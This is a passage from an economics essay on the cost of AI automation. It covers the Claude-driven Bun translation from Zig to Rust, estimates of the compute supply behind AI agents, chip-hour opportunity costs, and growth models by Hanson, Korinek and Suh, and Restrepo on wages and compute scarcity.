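A project from May 2026 comes closer to replacing a team. Bun, a widely used tool for running JavaScript programs, consisted of about 535,000 lines of code in the language Zig. *Rewriting Bun in Rust* (Sumner, 2026) describes how Sumner had Anthropic's Claude translate it into Rust, a language that prevents many memory errors. He ran about 50 automated workflows over 11 days, with up to 64 copies of Claude working at once. For each copy that wrote code, at least two others looked for mistakes.

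The compute would have cost about $165,000 at Anthropic's list prices. Sumner estimates that three engineers who knew the code well would have needed about a year. They would have cost about $860,000 at METR's rate of $143.61 an hour, so the compute would have cost 19% as much, or $27.50 per hour of human work replaced.

The $165,000 excludes Sumner's own time. He spent about three hours planning with Claude, then monitored the workflows for most of the 11 days and changed their instructions when something went wrong. Even if he had worked 24 hours a day, his time would have added only $38,000 at the same hourly rate, for a total of $203,000. The engineers would have been cheaper only if the human estimate was more than four times too high. Someone who knows the code well made that estimate, but it is a guess, and an error of that size is possible.

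The $165,000 covers only the work before the new code replaced the old, so it also omits later costs that are harder to estimate. The team later fixed 19 known errors that the translation had introduced and carried out 11 rounds of security review. A human translation would have needed some of this work too.

The project was also unusually easy to check. Bun already had a test suite with more than a million checks that worked regardless of the language Bun was written in, and the old code defined exactly what the new code should do. A firm that wants new software instead of a translation would have to decide what the software should do and write many of the tests itself.

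The result may also not be typical. Sumner works at Anthropic, which owns Bun, and used a version of Claude Fable 5 that was not yet on sale. People are also more likely to publish a success than an expensive failure. Willison (2026) notes on his blog that Anthropic's employees do not have to pay for their tokens. The $165,000 is therefore what a customer would have paid, by estimate, and Bun's team did not have to weigh that cost against salaries.

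Without AI, the team would realistically have kept the Zig code, so AI did not replace three engineers. Sumner writes that the team would never have spent a year on the translation, because it would have had to stop fixing bugs and adding features. AI made worthwhile a project that had been too expensive with human labour, and a model that only compares costs on existing tasks would leave out such projects.

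### If AI companies sell below cost

All of these cost figures for AI use prices or price estimates, which may differ from what it costs to provide AI. A company trying to win customers may sell tokens at a loss. AI then looks cheaper than it is, and firms that automate may face higher prices later. A company with little competition may charge far more than its costs, which has the opposite effect.

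A fivefold price rise would barely affect the GDPval result. GPT-5's fee would go from $0.76 to $3.80 per task, and the saving would fall from $54 to $51. The same rise would add $660,000 to the cost of the Bun translation. Including Sumner's time, the translation would then cost about as much as paying three engineers for a year.

The price of compute therefore matters most for long projects in which AI does nearly all the work and can check most of it automatically. For office work that a professional has to read and correct, firms save more from higher success rates and faster checks than from cheaper compute.

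## Whether there will be enough compute, and which tasks will get it

The 76 cents charged for GPT-5 to do most of a day's office work is the price of one more task on existing chips. If thousands of firms tried to hand whole departments' work to AI in the same year, they would bid for the same chips, and the price would rise unless those chips could do all the work.

### How many workers the chips could replace

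Epoch AI's *Is a compute crunch coming?* (2026) estimates how many tokens per second NVIDIA's newest chips could generate if they all ran Kimi K2.6, a trillion-parameter model that was the most capable open-weight model at the time. The estimate covers the 3.4 million Blackwell chips that NVIDIA had sold by the end of 2025, which made up about 40% of the world's AI computing capacity.

The calculation treats reading a request and writing the answer separately because they have different hardware limits. A model processes all the tokens of a request together, and arithmetic speed limits how fast it can do this. It writes the answer one token at a time, and memory speed is the limit because at each step the chips have to fetch 500 gigabytes of parameters, along with stored data about the conversation so far. Chips serving many users together can fetch the parameters once per step for all of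 them. For short requests, this helps up to about 870 users per rack of 72 chips, after which arithmetic becomes the limit.

Epoch AI checked this theory against 111 real runs of a nearly identical model. The chips reached about 65% of their rated arithmetic speed and 30% of their rated memory speed, which lowered the estimate for short requests by more than a third.

Converting tokens into workers takes a runtime requirement measured in tokens. In October 2025, Epoch AI suggested two ways to find one. People think at around 380 words a minute, which is about 240,000 tokens in an eight-hour day. On METR's software tasks, GPT-5 used between 100,000 and a million tokens for an hour of human work, or up to 8 million a day. Dividing a full day's output from the Blackwell chips by the lowest and highest of these figures gives:

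| Tokens read for every 1,000 written | Tokens written per second | Workers at 240,000 tokens a day | Workers at 8 million tokens a day |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8,000 | 20 billion | 7.2 billion | 216 million |
| 25,000 | 6 billion | 2.2 billion | 65 million |
| 128,000 | 500 million | 180 million | 5 million |

The lower two rows fit AI agents best. Coding agents read about 25,000 tokens per request on average, and long sessions reach several hundred thousand. With the higher requirement, which comes from real tasks, the chips could replace between 5 million and 65 million of the world's roughly 3.5 billion workers, and only on tasks the model can do. The estimate leaves out older chips and those of other makers, but it also assumes no Blackwell chips are used for training, so the two errors partly cancel.

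Other estimates fall in the same wide range. Epoch AI's estimate for OpenAI alone was 7 million digital workers, with a 90% interval from 400,000 to 300 million. Milkweed calculates in *Compute as People* that half an hour on an H100 replaces an hour of expert labour on tasks that AI can already do. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) estimates that the AI chips running at the end of 2025 were equivalent to 12 to 16 million H100s. At Milkweed's rate, 16 million H100s running 24 hours a day could do the work of about 100 million people working eight hours a day, or a tenth of the world's knowledge workers.

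Davidson's requirement of 10¹⁶ FLOP/s gives a much lower number. The same 16 million H100s could run 1.6 million copies, enough to replace about 5 million people working in three shifts, or one worker in 700. This is consistent with his claim that runtime compute is rarely a bottleneck, because he expects far more hardware to exist by the time AI can do most cognitive work. But the claim depends heavily on when that happens. The world's stock of AI compute roughly tripled in 2025. If it keeps tripling every year, there will be enough for a fifth of all human work around mid-2030, and for all of it around the end of 2031. At that rate, if AI were able to do a fifth of the work at the end of 2028, there would be enough chips for less than a fifth of that share.

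The requirement is probably too high for the tasks AI does now. Kimi K2.6 needs about 2 × 10¹³ FLOP/s to write 8 million tokens in eight hours, which is a five-hundredth of Davidson's figure. This estimate leaves out the computation for reading and the time the chips spend waiting for memory. Better software would also reduce the requirement. Compute could therefore be plentiful for routine work several years before it is for the hardest work.

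### Signs of a shortage

Epoch AI expects the number of tokens that the world's chips can generate with a fixed model to grow 3.4-fold a year. Demand seems to be growing faster. Google's models process 1.2 billion tokens a second, including input tokens, and the total for all providers is around 5 billion. Both figures have been rising about tenfold a year.

Software engineers alone could use much of the supply. Meta's 85,000 employees used 60 trillion tokens in one month, and Apple reportedly allows some of its engineers $300 of tokens a day. If every engineer who uses AI daily used it as heavily as these companies do, models would have to write between 200 million and 4 billion tokens a second for them. The chips could supply that if requests were short, but they could not supply the upper end of that range if requests were 128,000 tokens long.

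Better and more recent evidence on supply comes from Epoch AI's *Data Insights*, which reported in November 2026 that the capacity to run AI agents had grown 4.6-fold in a year, compared with 2.6-fold for computing capacity measured in 8-bit operations. The estimate combines chip sales with Epoch AI's Inference Performance Index, which accounts for memory and communication between chips as well as FLOP/s, according to *AI chips*, also from Epoch AI. Memory matters for agents because, as the research firm SemiAnalysis explains, long conversations fill the chips' fast memory and force the system to move data to slower storage. Counting FLOP/s alone therefore understated how quickly the supply of agents was growing.

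If demand rises tenfold a year and supply grows 4.6-fold, the ratio of demand to supply more than doubles every year. If supply grows only 3.4-fold, the ratio almost triples. But the tenfold figure counts tokens that companies served, so they must have had the chips to serve them. Smaller models, better software and idle capacity probably made up the difference. Epoch AI says it doesn't know the size of the models behind these tokens, so it cannot say how quickly demand for a model of fixed size is growing. Prices and rationing are more direct evidence of a shortage.

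### What a chip-hour is worth in its best use

Suppose a chip-hour costs $2 to supply and can replace either an hour of programming worth $80 or an hour of bookkeeping worth $30. If chips were plentiful, competition would push the price towards $2 and AI would do both. If chips were scarce, software companies would outbid other firms for them. If they pushed the price to $60, a firm would have to spend $60 on AI to save $30 of bookkeeping, so it would keep its bookkeepers even though AI could do the work with $2 of resources.

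The extra $58 reflects the *opportunity cost* of using a chip-hour for bookkeeping, which is the programming it could have done instead. The $58 is therefore not a waste or a mistake in the market. This opportunity cost is the market version of the shadow price in GATE, where a planner would also leave bookkeeping to people.

To see what happens as the supply of compute grows, suppose programming jobs differ in value. The first is worth $80 per chip-hour, and the value falls by $1 for each additional million chip-hours a day. There are 40 million hours of bookkeeping a day, each worth $30.

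| Chip-hours a day | Price | Used for programming | Used for bookkeeping |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 million | $60 | 20 million | None |
| 50 million | $30 | 50 million | None |
| 70 million | $30 | 50 million | 20 million |
| 90 million | $30 | 50 million | 40 million |
| 118 million | $2 | 78 million | 40 million |

The supply of compute can grow to two and a half times its starting level before it replaces any bookkeepers. Replacing all of them then takes another 40 million chip-hours, while the price stays at $30. If supply grew 3.4-fold a year and demand for programming stayed constant, the first bookkeepers would lose work after about nine months. If demand at every price grew as fast as supply, people would keep doing the bookkeeping indefinitely.

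The order in which AI takes over tasks depends on the total value of the human work that each chip-hour replaces, so the best-paid work isn't necessarily automated first. If a chip-hour replaced three hours of bookkeeping, it would save $90 there and only $80 in programming, so AI would take over bookkeeping first. Under the principle of *comparative advantage*, people keep the tasks where scarce compute would add the least, even if AI is better than them at everything.

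Actual prices have risen far less than in this example. Epoch AI reports that the price of an hour on an AI chip rose by about 30% in the first months of 2026. Anthropic agreed to pay its competitor xAI up to $15 billion a year for one data centre, which has the computing power of about 300,000 H100s, and part of another. Even if the whole sum were for the first data centre, the price would be $5.70 per H100-hour. At Milkweed's rate, an hour of expert work would then take less than $3 of compute.

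The shortage in 2026 was therefore real, but too mild to explain why people still do most technically automatable office work. The price may understate the shortage, because companies also ration access. Anthropic, for example, reduced its customers' usage limits at peak hours instead of raising prices until demand fell.

### When wages respond

The example held wages fixed, but automation changes them. Programmers who lose work to AI may apply for jobs as bookkeepers. If that lowers bookkeepers' pay to $20 an hour, the price of a chip-hour has to fall to $20 before AI can compete, which requires a supply of 60 million chip-hours a day instead of 50 million. People then keep bookkeeping work for longer but earn less for it.

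Wages could also rise, with bookkeepers' pay reaching $65, if cheap software helps firms grow and need more bookkeepers. A chip-hour at $60 would then be worth buying for bookkeeping too, and the extra demand would push up the price of compute. Which effect dominates depends on how quickly compute grows compared with the range of tasks it can do. Three growth models differ in their assumptions about this and in their conclusions.

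#### Hanson: computers keep getting cheaper

In *Economic Growth Given Machine Intelligence*, Hanson assumes that computers improve at a steady rate regardless of the rest of the economy. At first they are expensive and do only the few jobs where they have the greatest advantage over people. As their price falls, they take over more jobs, until they do most of them.

Wages rise at first, because cheaper computers make the remaining human work more productive. Later, the effect of computers replacing workers can outweigh this, and wages then fall as fast as the price of computers that could do the same work. If computers improve by 40% a year, a wage of $30 tied to their price drops to about $5.60 in five years. Meanwhile, economic growth rises from about 4% a year to close to 40%, the rate at which computers improve. *Economic Growth Given Machine Intelligence* describes a population explosion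 of machine minds, in which consumption per mind falls even though total output grows rapidly.

This model assumes that the price of compute falls steadily, so accepting lower wages cannot protect jobs for long. A bookkeeper who accepts $20 instead of $30 gains a little over a year before computers can do the work for less. But the assumption leaves out shortages in which companies bid up the price of chips even as the chips get cheaper to make.

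#### Korinek and Suh: automation races against capital

*Scenarios for the Transition to AGI* (Korinek and Suh, 2024) ranks tasks by complexity. As technology advances, increasingly complex tasks become automatable, but machines can do them only after the economy has built up enough capital through saving. The model treats capital as a whole and doesn't give compute its own growth rate. Wages depend on how fast automation proceeds relative to capital accumulation.

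A simplified version shows how the race works. Suppose that every task needs the same amount of work and that one unit of capital does as much as one worker on any automatable task. If a share s of tasks is automatable, capital takes over all of them only when

K / L ≥ s / (1 − s),

where K is the number of units of capital and L is the number of workers. At s = 50%, this takes one unit of capital per worker. It takes four at 80% and 19 at 95%. With 3.5 billion workers, automating 80% of tasks would therefore take 14 billion digital workers.

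Below this level, people still do some automatable tasks, and a worker can earn no more than a unit of capital does. Above it, people work only on tasks that machines cannot do, and their scarcity raises their wages. A sudden jump in what AI can do may therefore lower wages because there are too few machines to do all the automatable tasks. Investment in more machines can raise wages again.

In the long run, wages may rise forever if there are always enough tasks too complex for machines, but they collapse if human tasks have a maximum complexity and machines reach it. Korinek and Suh add that factors in fixed supply, such as land, may make the fall worse. Their condition for K is a more demanding test of abundance than the cost of a single digital worker, because the compute needed to use AI everywhere grows steeply as AI becomes more capable.

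#### Restrepo: some work is never worth the compute

Restrepo (2025), in *We Won't be Missed*, assumes that AI can do all economically valuable work and that compute keeps growing. He divides work into *bottleneck* tasks, without which growth would slow down, and *supplementary* tasks, which growth doesn't depend on. In his model, the economy eventually automates all bottleneck work but may leave some supplementary work to people.

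In the long run, output follows

Y = A × (Q + Σ c(s) × H(s)),

where Q is the amount of compute, H(s) is the number of people with skill s, c(s) is the compute needed to reproduce the work of one of them, and A is the output from one unit of compute. People whose work AI also does earn A × c(s), which is the opportunity cost of the compute that could replace them. People who do the remaining supplementary work earn less than that, which is why it isn't worth moving compute to their tasks.

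Suppose all human work is equivalent to 100 units of compute. If Q is also 100, labour's share of output is 50%. If Q grows to 10,000, the share drops to about 1%, even if nobody's wage has changed. In Restrepo's model, average wages stay above their level before AGI, because people gain from the output of bottleneck work that compute has taken over. Hanson's result differs because Restrepo's model values each additional unit of compute at A, however much there already is. But if better software reduced c(s), the same formula implies that wages would fall.

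Fortune (2026) quotes Restrepo's suggestion that much of today's work "may never be automated". Compute might go to reducing threats to human survival, for example, instead of to jobs that matter little for growth. If so, people would permanently keep doing some tasks that AI could do, even with enormous amounts of compute.

This argument depends on compute always having a better use. In the chip-hour example, the price falls to $2 once firms run out of valuable programming jobs, and AI then takes all the bookkeeping. Davidson guesses that unlimited AGIs would raise GDP only about sixfold without more machines and buildings, which also implies that extra compute would eventually be worth very little. Thompson, Lashkari and Maghzian (2025), in *Discussion*, describe Restrepo's results as predictions for a world with abundant computing resources. The results therefore provide little evidence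 on wages while compute is scarce.

### Whether supply can keep growing

Evidence from late 2026 is mixed. Epoch AI finds that the computing capacity added each quarter has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024, down from roughly sixfold in 2023. Signs of a further slowdown are not statistically significant and may reflect a lull before NVIDIA's next generation of chips, Rubin, appears in the sales figures.

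Other suppliers and larger sites are adding capacity quickly. The chip company Broadcom shipped twice as much computing power in TPUs, the AI chips that Google designs, in the third quarter of 2026 as in the second. The third-quarter shipments were equivalent to 2 million H100s, at least an eighth of all the AI compute running at the end of 2025. The size of the largest AI data centre has doubled every seven months since August 2024, according to Epoch AI.

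Memory is a more serious constraint than processors. Epoch AI's *Our latest work* lists high-bandwidth memory and advanced packaging, the process that joins memory and processors in one unit, as the bottlenecks on chip production in 2025. By May 2026, memory accounted for nearly two thirds of the cost of AI chip components. The constraint is a particular problem for agents, because long conversations need a lot of memory. Agent capacity has grown 4.6-fold, which suggests that manufacturers have so far supplied the memory agents need.

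Epoch AI considers electricity less of a bottleneck than many people think, and finds that companies can build one-gigawatt data centres in two years or less. But those assessments date from late 2025, and if construction takes two years, supply cannot respond quickly to a jump in demand.

Money may run short before electricity does. Spending on AI chips and data centres was approaching $1 trillion a year in 2026. Epoch AI's *AI data centers* projected in June that, in the third quarter, the combined investment of Microsoft, Amazon, Alphabet, Meta and Oracle would exceed the cash from their operations. To keep expanding at the same rate, they would then need to borrow, draw on savings or raise money from investors. But customers are also spending far more on compute. Epoch AI's *AI scaling* reports that Anthropic spent nearly $10 billion on compute and infrastructure in the third quarter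 of 2026, compared with $433 million in all of 2023.

At the higher token requirement, there was enough capacity for about 5 million workers on the longest requests. Raising that to 500 million would take three years if capacity grew 4.6-fold a year, almost four at 3.4-fold and five at 2.5-fold. If investment stopped growing, companies could still add chips every year, but a hundredfold increase would take much longer unless software improved quickly.

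### Compute that developers keep for themselves

AI developers also compete with their own customers for chips. OpenAI divided its compute about evenly between research and customers in 2025, and Epoch AI estimates that it had the equivalent of 1.7 million H100s at the end of that year. OpenAI could have sold more AI work by training less, but it presumably expected better models to earn more later than the extra sales would have earned immediately.

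Davidson expected leading companies to use their best AI on their own research first, and there are signs of this. Epoch AI found in October 2026 that OpenAI researchers' use of coding agents, valued at customer prices, had recently been doubling about every month. That rate cannot last long, since it would mean a 4,000-fold increase in a year, but it shows how quickly internal use can grow when users aren't limited by a customer's budget.

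If developers keep half their compute for research, they would delay the automation of other work by months. A developer that splits its compute equally between research and customers could serve twice as much work if it gave all of it to customers, but capacity growth of 3.4-fold a year provides the same increase in about seven months. The delay would be longer if the share that developers keep rose well above half.

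Leading developers also used less than half of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025. The rest went to smaller developers, open-weight models, systems that recommend videos and advertisements, and other uses. Higher prices can shift some of the chips behind these uses to office automation without anyone building new ones. But the share of compute outside the leading developers may shrink quickly. OpenAI already had 10% to 15% of the compute in use, and AI 2027's *Compute Forecast* projects that the largest AI companies will reach shares of 15% to 20% by the end of 2027. In an illustration by Epoch AI, OpenAI and Anthropic start with a combined 20% and quadruple their compute every year while the world's total triples. After five years, they have about 80%.

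Compute can also move from research to customers when the price is high enough. xAI built a data centre for its own AI work, then agreed to rent it to Anthropic. A developer with a less popular model may earn more by renting its chips to a competitor than by training a successor. Such rentals increase the supply for customers even if the market leaders keep half of their own compute for research.
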